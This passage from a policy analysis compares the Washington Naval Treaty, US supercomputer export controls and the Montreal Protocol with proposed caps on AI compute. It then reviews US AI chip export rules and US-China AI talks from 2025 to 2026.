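### Whether the navies became more equal

The answer depends on what the three largest navies would have built without a treaty. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* projects their fleets for 1926:

| | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships in 1926 without a treaty | 51 | 35 | 26 |
| Modern ships among them | 28 | 27 | 24 |
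| Capital ships under the treaty | 20 | 18 | 10 |

The last row is a projection for when Britain and the United States had each finished the two new ships the treaty permitted. Japan would then have had 74% as many capital ships as the United States, and 89% as many modern ones. The treaty gave Japan 60% of the American tonnage. The United States gained the most, rising from 69% of Britain's total to formal parity.

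But the projection assumes that Japan could have paid for 16 new capital ships in six years. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, thought his country could not compete with American shipbuilding. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he reasoned that if Japan accepted limits, the Americans would have to shrink their fleet as well. British ministers also expected the United States to outbuild them. The treaty left the United States with less naval power than it would have had after the race these leaders feared.

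Japan was also stronger in its own region than its tonnage suggests. The treaty barred the United States from strengthening its bases in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain from strengthening Hong Kong. Both countries needed ships in other oceans, so a Japanese fleet three-fifths the size of either country's could still be the strongest in the western Pacific.

The ratios therefore ended Britain's naval dominance and limited the United States to a level it might otherwise have exceeded. The two countries together had 61% of the five members' capital-ship tonnage, and Japan could not exceed its allowance however rich it became. A freeze of today's compute shares would put China in a position similar to Japan's, but with about a seventh of the American total, where Japan had three-fifths.

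### From battleships to aircraft carriers

In 1922 the navies had already used most of their allowed battleship tonnage but hardly any of their carrier tonnage, according to a U.S. Navy history. The treaty also let each country build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons from hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States and Japan each converted two unfinished capital ships into carriers under this provision.

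These rules let navies correct early mistakes with carriers. A battleship had to be 20 years old before its owner could replace it, but the treaty classed all existing carriers as experimental, so navies could replace them at any age. The rules for modernising old battleships also favoured protection against new threats. Owners could add up to 3,000 tons to protect a ship against aircraft and submarines, but only France and Italy had a general right to thicken side armour or fit bigger guns.

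The naval historian John Kuehn argues in *Agents of Innovation* that the freeze on battleships left the US Navy stronger by 1941 (reviewed under the same title by Pearlman, 2010). This fits the theory of directed innovation, but the treaty was only one of several pressures on the navies. Hone and Mandeles (1987) note in *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* that the British, Japanese and American fleets were also coping with smaller budgets while they absorbed new technology.

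Carriers would also have been developed without the treaty, since six were already in service or under construction when it took effect. Four of the six were British, yet by 1941 the American and Japanese navies led in carrier aviation. Britain and the United States had identical allowances, so the treaty cannot explain why the United States overtook Britain.

The limits on cruisers had worse results. Navies competed to fit as much as possible into 10,000 tons, and designers saved weight with welded hulls, lighter machinery and thinner armour. Two early French cruisers, *Duquesne* and *Tourville*, were virtually unprotected, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The definition of tonnage excluded fuel, so a ship's range did not count against the limit. Some Italian and Japanese cruisers weighed well over 10,000 tons, but their governments declared less and the treaty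 had no inspectors.

### The firms that made armour and guns

Shipyards could switch to carriers and cruisers, but there was little other use for thick armour plate or 16-inch guns. Britain completed 19 capital ships between 1914 and 1920, nearly three a year, according to StrategyPage. The treaty and its extension let Britain start only two in the 15 years to the end of 1936, about 95% fewer per year.

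Vickers and Armstrong Whitworth, the two largest British makers of naval guns and armour, merged their arms businesses in 1927. When Britain rearmed in the late 1930s, its mills could not produce enough armour, and the navy bought some from Czechoslovakia. The treaty was not the only cause, because wartime orders would have ended anyway and British governments were cutting spending.

The loss resembles the 87% fall in chip sales in the earlier example of a freeze. Innovation in carriers did not keep the armour mills busy, and Britain could not quickly rebuild their capacity when it needed armour again. A freeze on compute could similarly spare companies that also make phone processors while ruining those that do little except stack memory for AI chips.

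### Japan's departure

The treaty would end for all members two years after any one of them gave notice, though not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in 1934. Maurer and Maurer explain that a new generation of Japanese naval leaders accepted that the United States could outbuild them but doubted that it had the political will. At first President Roosevelt seemed to prove them right by holding back in the hope of further talks. In the late 1930s he ordered a fleet far too large for Japan to match, and Japan attacked in 1941, before that fleet was ready.

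*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank that opposes binding limits on AI, argues instead that the treaty favoured the country willing to defect, because the others had spent years designing their navies around limits that Japan then abandoned. Japan did gain a head start, but the notice clause gave its rivals two years' warning. Its advantage lasted only until the United States chose to build more ships, which it could do because the treaty had not limited its shipbuilding industry.

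Similarly, a state with the best chip industry could regain its lead soon after a compute cap ended, unless the treaty also limited factories. Other states would have much less warning than rival naval powers had in the 1930s. The Washington rules let a country start a replacement ship three years before the old one reached the end of its term, which suggests that negotiators expected construction to take about three years. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre will take 12 months to build, according to Finke.

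### American supercomputer controls

In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main producers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a history written for Congress, describe how the American rules developed. They used a unit called MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and exporters needed a licence for any computer above a threshold. (A single H100 performs thousands of times as many operations a second as the highest threshold in the table below.)

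In 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports, an idea it revived for AI chips in 2025. Close allies in the first tier could buy any computer without a licence. Countries in the second tier, which included South America and much of Asia, needed a licence for computers above 10,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). In the third tier, which included China, Russia and India, the threshold was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Countries in the fourth tier, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost no computers.

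These thresholds applied to individual machines. A Chinese university could buy any number of computers below the limit, so the rules resembled a cap on cluster size and never capped a country's total compute. The government also kept raising them:

| Year of announcement | Licence needed above (MTOPS), civilian buyers in China or Russia |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
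| 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Much of the increase happened because ordinary computers got faster. By 2004 a new desktop machine performed 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many office computers would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rule. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the launch of Intel's Itanium processor. A popular server with 32 of these processors ran at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new threshold.

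Technology did not force every increase, though. The Cold War had ended, and American companies wanted to sell more abroad. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the 1996 relaxation. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the decision relied on a Stanford study that offered little evidence that supercomputers had become impossible to control.

### Ordinary computers, linked together

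In 1998 the controls still seemed to work. A companion GAO report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), found that third-tier countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. Japanese and American companies were competing to sell machines of 20,000 MTOPS or more, while the best Chinese computers probably reached about 2,500. India's reached about 2,000, and Russia may never have built anything faster.

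Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective. The threshold was then 28,000 MTOPS, but engineers had linked uncontrolled computers into clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS. One cluster pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, a third-tier country. The two reports are compatible because the first was mainly about whether a buyer could get a supercomputer from another seller, while the second was about whether a buyer could build one from ordinary parts.

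Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that homemade clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, engineers had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand. The controls may therefore have kept China and India behind in useful computing even after both countries could match the permitted speed. No study measured that gap, so the controls' effect on equality remains uncertain.

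Smuggling and diversion weakened the controls further. Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons centre. It agreed to move them to a civilian site only after two years of talks. By January 2002, American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers.

Some of these weaknesses would be smaller for AI chips. Clusters in the 1990s used the same processors as office computers, whereas today's largest AI clusters use specialised chips from a few suppliers. The MIRI draft also counts linked chips together, which closes the most obvious gap in the old rules. But a buyer could still spread small clusters across many sites.

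MTOPS also became a problem because it ignored memory speed and the connections between processors, which often determined how useful a machine was. By 2006 the government had replaced it with a measure in trillions of operations per second, as GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) notes. Negotiators who capped AI compute in FLOP/s would face similar complaints when memory and networking improved.

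### What the controls did to American makers

American computer companies argued that controls would shift sales to foreign rivals, who would spend the profits on research and eventually overtake them. When GAO looked for such losses in 1998, the companies could not identify any sale to a third-tier country that they had lost to a foreign competitor. The controls could still have cost them revenue, since a Chinese buyer who was refused a licence might have bought a slower machine or none at all.

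The sales at stake were small in any case. In 2004 the United States exported $780 million of computers and components to China, about 3% of its worldwide exports of these goods. License applications for exports to China in this sector covered only $35 million. Even if officials had refused them all and research had fallen in proportion to sales, the drop would have been too small to notice.

American supercomputers kept improving while the controls were in force. In late 2004 and early 2005, machines from SGI and IBM took the world speed record from NEC of Japan, raising it from 41 trillion operations a second to 92 trillion. Federal programmes, which spent $1.8 billion on high-performance computing research and development in 2000, probably helped. But American companies could still sell freely at home and to close allies, so their situation was more like Nvidia's under today's export controls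 than like a worldwide freeze.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, insulating foam and aerosol sprays, and to clean microchips. In the 1970s scientists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete ban. Members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. Within a decade, production and consumption had fallen by more than 80%.

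Economists disagree about whether the treaty caused companies to invent substitutes for CFCs or was easy to sign because substitutes already existed. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by listing the 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She then searched American patents and scientific articles for mentions of them and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.

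To estimate what would have happened without the treaty, Dugoua compared these molecules with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but do not affect ozone. She chose the 28 whose patent or article counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. Using difference-in-differences, she found that the treaty led to about 21 extra patents a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1992, compared with an average of 5.4 before. It also led to about 13 extra articles a year through 1995, compared with 2.2 before. The increase in patents became statistically significant in 1989, two years after the agreement.

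These estimates are probably too high, because 40% of the patents mention more than one molecule and count once for each. Dugoua's second method avoids this by treating all 14 substitutes as one. It compares them with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of pollutants chosen to match the substitutes' history before the treaty. The increases were smaller but still large:

| | Extra per year for all substitutes together | Increase |
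|---|---|---|
| Patents, 1988 to 1992 | 84 | 135% |
| Articles, 1988 to 1995 | 49 | 177% |

The result includes the effects of later amendments to the 1987 Montreal Protocol and of the national laws that carried them out, so it can't be credited to the original treaty alone.

### Whether the inventions already existed

Dugoua's monthly figures show that patenting rose gradually after the treaty, without a spike. This suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions, since they would have rushed to patent them once the treaty created a market. But in the first weeks, DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, filed some patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they may have had a head start on a few technologies.

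Manufacturers had begun looking for CFC substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1981, when they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Few customers would have paid that much while CFCs were legal. Patenting later rose sharply even for most substitutes with only industrial uses, such as precision cleaning, which suggests that public alarm about the ozone hole alone did not drive the research.

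Of the 566 companies that patented CFC substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, but the other 13% still filed 57% of the patents. A limit can therefore attract new inventors without displacing the established ones.

Dugoua also uses these results to explain how the treaty grew stricter. Economic theory predicts that countries will sign an environmental agreement only when compliance is cheap, and the cuts agreed in 1987 were modest. Those cuts pushed companies to develop substitutes, which lowered the expected cost of deeper cuts. Governments could then agree to a ban that they could not have agreed to three years earlier.

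### Who owned the substitutes

The protocol did not at first restrict poorer countries' use of CFCs, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to help pay for those countries' transition. On paper these terms were much more generous to poorer countries than equal limits would have been, but companies in rich countries owned almost all of the new technology. American applicants held about 60% of the patents on substitutes, Europeans about 25% and Japanese about 12%.

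An extra compute allowance would help a lagging state only if it could also afford the chips and had access to good algorithms. A treaty could include funding for both, as the ozone fund paid for new equipment, but this would cost much more.

### Comparing the three cases with AI chips

| | Capital ships | Supercomputers | CFCs | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of counting | Low: a few dozen ships, known by name | High once buyers could link ordinary machines | Moderate: tonnes from a limited number of producers | Moderate: about 20 million chips, many hard to trace |
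| Main substitutes | Carriers and cruisers | Clusters of ordinary computers | New chemicals, recycling | Better algorithms, small linked clusters |
| Pace of change | Ships replaced after 20 years | Threshold doubled about once a year | Most use ended within a decade | Chip speed rises about 62% a year |

The R Street Institute objects that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". This is a fair criticism of rules that try to measure a model's ability by its parameter count, but it applies less to hardware, where H100-equivalents could serve the same purpose as tons. They would be a rougher measure, though naval tonnage also had problems, including false declarations and the exclusion of fuel. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington treaty listed the ships to be scrapped by name. Inspectors could list large data centres in a similar way, but could hardly list every chip.

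The National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, raises a more serious objection. It argues that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on industrial inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. A battleship had no civilian use, so scrapping one saved money, but taking away 55 of a leader's 75 units of compute would also affect its hospitals, banks and software companies. The leader would give up much more than the naval powers did and would presumably demand better terms.

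AI chips improve so quickly that fixed rules would soon be out of date. The Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider new technology. At the recent trend, AI chips become about 47 times as fast in that time. An AI treaty would need reviews every year or so, and members could use each one to reopen the bargain over how much compute each may have.

### When a substitute defeats the limit

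The ozone treaty's success depended on substitutes that did less harm than CFCs. Companies could meet their customers' needs and the treaty's aims with the same invention. The substitute for the battleship, by contrast, was the aircraft carrier, which could sink ships at much longer range, so although the naval treaty saved money, it did not end the competition.

If a compute cap is meant to prevent dangerous AI, its substitutes, mainly better algorithms, would be closer to aircraft carriers than to new refrigerants. Partly for that reason, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and Heim, 2024) recommends using a threshold to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny, rather than as a precise measure of danger.

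The ozone case is encouraging for chipmakers only under some kinds of cap. People still wanted refrigerators after the 1987 treaty, and DuPont could sell a different coolant. A cap on the number of chips would work similarly, since a faster chip is a legal substitute for several slow ones. Under a cap on FLOP/s, the main substitute is a better algorithm, which a chipmaker might not be able to sell. Dugoua did not estimate how the treaty affected research on CFCs themselves, which would be the closer parallel to research on faster chips.

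The size of the response is also uncertain. Dugoua notes that an earlier study had expected even a mild limit to raise CFC prices by 500% to 1,000%. Combined with the 135% increase in patents, this implies that each 1% rise in price led to 0.14% to 0.27% more patents. If the same held for compute, doubling chip prices would increase work on substitutes by 14% to 27%. That would make up for little of the lost chip research in the earlier examples, where spending fell by 63% to 87%, unless research on algorithms was already much larger than chip research.

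### The choice of cases

Three famous cases cannot show how often limits succeed, and other cases would suggest a different answer. R Street Institute also discusses the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed while secretly building a huge weapons programme. That treaty is a much worse precedent for equality, because the states that complied fell behind without knowing it. Biological weapons are far easier to hide than battleships, and compute is somewhere in between.

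Governments also sign treaties when conditions favour agreement. In 1921 American voters wanted lower spending, Britain was in a deep recession, and Japanese leaders expected to lose an arms race. In 1987 industry thought it could meet the first targets on time. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, inspections cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. The analysis uses arms control to work out what inspectors must be able to see, not as evidence that rivals will agree.

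The evidence on innovation is also uneven, because only the ozone study has a comparison group that allows an estimate of the treaty's effect. None of the three cases involved a lasting freeze on a technology that was both improving as fast as AI chips and in demand across the whole economy. The 95% fall in British battleship construction comes closest in size to such a freeze, but aircraft were about to make battleships obsolete.

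## The record since 2025: US caps, Chinese offers and talks on AI limits

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a limit on how much AI compute most countries could buy. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revived the country tiers of the 1990s supercomputer controls. The old controls limited the speed of single machines, but the new rule capped a country's total compute, a step CNAS (2025) called "unprecedented". The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, never enforced the rule.

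### A number for every middle-tier country

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, then made exceptions that depended on which of three groups the buyer belonged to:

| Group | Members | Access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence for companies based there, if they certify that they will follow rules on resale and cloud access |
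| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen | Limited amounts |
| Third | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, along with Macau | Officials normally refuse a licence |

The limits use a unit called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of nearly 16,000 (990 × 16). A chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers keeps the same TPP, so the unit avoids the ambiguity over whether Horinger would break a ceiling in FLOP/s.

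A buyer in a middle-tier country had several routes, each with its own limit. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* converts most of them into H100-equivalents:

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchases | 26.9 million a year for each buyer | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million for each country through 2027 | 49,900 |
| Ordinary licences, after the government gives security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion for each country through 2027 | 99,800 |
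| A company that passes a security review | 633 million in each country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

The country cap covered all chips installed under ordinary licences over three years, though owners could replace failed chips. Small purchases and chips belonging to approved companies did not count towards the cap.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the company limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The company limit would have grown 2.7-fold during 2026, close to the recent growth in the world's stock of compute, and then stayed flat throughout 2027. If the largest clusters had kept growing 2.6-fold a year, approved companies would have been about 22 months behind by the end of 2027, unless officials had raised the limit.

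The country cap was too high to keep every middle-tier state from doing large training runs. The rule treated 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for the most dangerous models. On the earlier H100 assumptions, 49,900 chips would complete such a run in about 77 days. A government would have had to put almost every chip in the country into one cluster to do this, so the cap would have restricted everyday use of AI more than it restricted a determined national project.

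The rule also required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials would normally have refused one for any country outside the first group. Models with published weights were exempt, as were unpublished models trained with less compute than a model as capable as the best published one. A strong Chinese model with published weights would therefore have reduced the number of American models that Washington could keep from other countries.

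### Limits on where American companies could build

American cloud companies could apply for a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside the third group, in return for accepting limits on where they kept their compute. A company with a million H100-equivalents would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put no more than 250,000 outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 70,000 in any one middle-tier country.

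These percentages are the closest the United States has come to limiting its own side's compute, but they restricted where chips were located, not how many there were. A company at its 7% limit in Malaysia could install another seven chips there only if its worldwide total grew by a hundred. If it was also at its 50% limit, at least half of that hundred had to be in the United States, so it could expand abroad only if it also expanded at home.

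The percentages would have done little to constrain the industry as a whole. CSIS, citing SemiAnalysis, estimated that more than half of AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and more than three-quarters was in the first group as a whole. The five largest American owners had 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so the 50% rule would have required them to keep only about 35% of the world total in the United States, which already hosted 72%. But the limits would have hurt particular companies, above all Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia.

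### The same ceiling for India and Yemen

The country cap made middle-tier states equal only on paper. Each had the same ceiling of 49,900 H100-equivalents, whatever its size or wealth, and none could outbid the rest for ordinary licences. But Yemen was never likely to spend the roughly $1.25 billion needed to reach the ceiling, while India could afford to and would have wanted far more chips. The cap allowed about 34 H100-equivalents per million people in India and 5,500 in Switzerland.

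The other routes would have undone much of the equality. A country with two approved companies could have reached about 690,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, roughly 14 times the basic cap. Approval required a demanding review by four American agencies, and companies with few ties to Chinese suppliers had the best chance. Wealthy states with close relations to Washington would therefore have ended up with more compute than the rest of the tier.

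None of this would have brought the tier's compute close to that of the United States. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 290 times the basic cap. Colossus 2 alone holds 22 times the cap, and even Horinger exceeds it. The US total had no cap, so the ratio would have kept rising. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, a fixed allowance's share of it would have fallen to about an eighteenth of its original level after three years.

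CSIS calculates that a country could buy 50,000 H100s under the cap, but only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. The smaller number of chips does the same amount of computing, so the drop makes the loss look worse than it is. The country does fall behind states that can buy newer chips without giving up older ones. The conversion also shows that a cap in TPP works like one in FLOP/s, because a buyer that has reached either cap gains little from a faster chip.

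### What middle-tier states and companies objected to

The Diplomat (2025) argued that the rule implied a "two-tiered world order" in which a few countries would dominate the rest, and that it would probably backfire. The tiers divided even America's allies, with only 10 of the European Union's 27 members in the first group. That group left out Poland and the Baltic states despite their strong support for American security policy, and the European Commission publicly objected.

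Malaysia had the most to lose. CSIS cites a projection that its data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of it suited to Nvidia's best chips. By the conversion used earlier for smuggled chips, that portion could hold 1.2 million to 2.1 million H100-equivalents, at least 23 times the basic cap. American companies could have supplied some of this capacity under their own limits. But the Chinese company ByteDance expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia, and one purpose of the rule was to cut off such arrangements.

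Some middle-tier states stood to gain. Parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for every advanced chip, and the rule would have let them buy small numbers without one. CSIS thought the United Arab Emirates was well placed to win approval for its companies.

CSIS accepted that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term. Its main worry was that, over time, a group of middle-tier states might build a supply of less advanced chips and models that did not depend on Washington. These states would also have had a reason to favour open models, which the rule did not restrict. Building their own supply would resemble the response of Chinese manufacturers after 2007, who did more research on the products they could no longer buy. The comparison is loose, since a middle-tier state could still buy tens of thousands of American chips and most such states have no chip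 industry to build on.

Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Oracle's executive vice president, Ken Glueck, attacked it in a series of blog posts. Both companies stood to lose sales. But the likely damage to chip research looks small. The United States and China together have about 82% of the world's compute, which leaves 18% for the allies and the middle tier combined. If middle-tier buyers accounted for half of that 18% and the rule halved their purchases, chipmakers would lose 4.5% of their sales. With an elasticity of research spending to sales of 0.5, they would cut research by about 2%. They might have lost no sales in 2026, when other customers were waiting for chips.

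Equal ceilings would have kept chipmakers' sales well below the combined limit. About 150 middle-tier countries, each allowed 49,900 H100-equivalents, could together have bought 7.5 million, more than a third of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Most would have bought very few, while Malaysia and India would have reached their limits. A treaty with equal national allowances would have the same problem unless states could sell their unused allowances. Trading would help chipmakers and raise money for poor states, but it would also let rich states buy more than an equal share.

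### The case for the rule

In its own defence, the bureau first cited smuggling by Chinese companies, which had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. It said a worldwide licence requirement would let officials see where chips went. The cap would also spread security standards, because a company that wanted more than the basic amount would have to protect its chips and models better.

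Another argument was that delay would save lives, because if the strongest models reached other countries a generation late, governments would have time to learn what each one could do and prepare defences. Hospitals and schools would lose little, since anyone outside the third group could keep using American models over the internet. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the rule withheld the benefits of AI, but it leaves states dependent on the US, because a state that reaches a model only through an American company can lose access whenever the US government decides to cut it off.

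The bureau also wanted to keep the centre of AI development in friendly countries. Rhodium Group inferred in *Silent Saboteurs* that one aim was to concentrate the deployment of compute. Heim (2025) asked in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* whether export controls could create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States. The bureau wrote that national security required the United States to keep its technological lead. Equality within the middle tier was a by-product of giving every country in it the same cap, which was simpler and more predictable than 150 separate negotiations.

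### Withdrawal before anyone had to comply

The rule became law on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported a week before the deadline that the Trump administration intended to repeal the rule and wanted something simpler. On May 13 the bureau told its officers not to enforce the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The complaint about burdens has some support, since American cloud companies would have had to meet 19 requirements to qualify for worldwide approval. The announcement still kept the goal of staying ahead, promising to keep chips from adversaries and to "maintain global AI dominance".

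The two administrations differed over how the US should use its lead. Biden's rule would have rationed chips to keep most countries a generation behind, while Trump preferred to sell them more. In July 2025, the White House (2025) ordered officials to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology, so that other countries would depend less on technology from adversaries. The bureau also issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips on the day it dropped Biden's rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the guidance covered use of the chips anywhere in the world.

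Selling American chips freely narrows the gap in compute between countries but may deepen the dependence that Farrell and Newman describe. A country that fills its data centres with these chips has more compute than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed, but it would also lose more if the US imposed an embargo.

In December 2025 the United States also launched the Pax Silica declaration, in which Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and other partners agreed to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Several members host bottlenecks in chip production, so closer cooperation could strengthen their joint control over everyone else's supply, though the declaration itself doesn't cap any country's compute.

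### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. In November 2026 the United States issued a regulation against this, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI.) Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the regulation works.

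Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100-equivalents) to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The limit applies wherever the data centre is, and it covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is Chinese. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, even if it bought its chips for another purpose. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get one.

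At the limit of 760 H100-equivalents, a data centre could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP for a Chinese customer in about 51 days, but one of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 14 years. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to split a large run among several sites. A Chinese company could still rent up to the limit from each of many unconnected sites, which would be awkward for training but adequate for running finished models.

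For this purpose, the regulation therefore counts a rented chip against the country where the user's company has its headquarters. The United States had already used two other methods in the Diffusion Rule, whose country cap counted chips by location and whose percentage limits added up the chips each company owned.

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences for advanced chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere. This is plausible for Malaysia, because its records of server shipments differ greatly from China's. Singapore needs licences even though it is a member of Pax Silica.

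American companies are exempt from the new requirement in all five countries, as long as the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian rival waits for a licence. Malaysia's total compute might hardly fall, but Americans would own more of it. For a state that wants independence from the leader, this could be worse than the Diffusion Rule, which would at least have given its own companies a known allowance.

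The new regulation also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. Friendly countries no longer face a numerical cap on compute. Officials instead decide case by case, which gives them more bargaining power and buyers less certainty. Chipmakers may therefore avoid some lawful buyers in Southeast Asia, as the suppliers in the New York Fed's study did in China.

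### Raising the others instead

A government can also try to narrow the gap by helping the states that are behind. In September 2026 Xi Jinping offered other countries an open-source AI network. CSIS had observed that China was presenting itself as the champion of open models, through companies such as DeepSeek, while the United States built a closed system.

Open models cost their owner little to share, and users can run and modify them without asking permission. They give states access to models of the same quality, but states with more compute can still run more copies. The offer also requires no sacrifice from China, which has far less compute than the United States and would gain influence if other states built their services on Chinese models.

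Donating or pooling compute would directly address the shortage of chips. In the earlier example, the leader has 75 units, a second state has 15 and a third has 10. If the leader gave the third state 5 units, its advantage over that state would fall from 7.5:1 to 4.7:1. The world total would stay the same, so chipmakers would lose nothing at first, and they would sell more if the leader then replaced those units.

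Raising other states to near-parity would be very expensive. A common ceiling of 20 units cuts the leader's advantage over the second state to 4:3. To reach the same ratio without reducing the leader's compute, the other two states would each need about 56 units, 87.5 more in total than they have now. If one unit is a hundredth of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, they would need another 17.5 million. At the $25,000 per chip that CSIS used, the chips alone would cost about $440 billion. By the time anyone had built the factories and data centres, the leader would have moved further ahead.

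| | Common ceiling of 20 units | Other states raised to 56 units |
|---|---|---|
| World total | Falls from 100 units to 45 | Rises from 100 units to 187.5 |
| Leader's own compute | Falls by 73% | Unchanged |
| Sales of new chips | Collapse at first | Rise |
| Main cost | Services the leader can no longer run | About $440 billion in chips |

This route avoids the conflict between equality and chip progress because the market grows. For the same reason, it does nothing to slow dangerous AI development, and a state worried about a rival's secret project would have more large data centres to watch.

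A donor could afford a smaller version. For $1.25 billion, it could give a poor country as much compute as the Diffusion Rule's basic cap, enough for many public services. Control of the chips would matter as much as their number, because a donor that kept them in its own data centres could end the recipient's cheap access. Members of a coalition of democracies that pooled their compute would also have to settle who controls it, and countries outside the coalition would be in the same position as those excluded from Belfield's partnership.

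### Talks about incidents

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but not limits on how much of it each may have. Trump and Xi met in Washington for three days in September 2026. Afterwards, the White House announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about serious incidents (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next meeting was due by November, the month of the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen.

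CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel, but it reports no major breakthroughs. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises. It was unclear which AI incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

None of these measures caps compute or requires either country to disclose how much it has. An incident channel could still help a later agreement. In Gan's model, a state needs to detect cheating and respond within months, and officials who already talk to each other could resolve a false alarm faster. But the channel relies on what each government chooses to reveal, so it can't replace inspections.

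Trump had meanwhile rejected a proposal from the AI industry to pace development. Berkowitz notes that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. Companies could slow the training or release of stronger models while adding as many data centres as before, so pacing would not in itself have limited compute. In Gan's model, adding data centres gradually shortens the time available to respond to a cheat.

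Seven weeks after the summit, the United States issued its new restrictions on remote access. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had been the official focused on creating the incident channel. American leaders evidently see no contradiction between talking to China about shared dangers and restricting its compute. Chinese leaders may disagree, and could reasonably ask why they should accept a joint limit from a government that is already imposing a one-sided limit and losing little by it.

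### Whether the leader would limit itself

Across two very different administrations, every American limit on compute applied to other countries or to where American companies could build:

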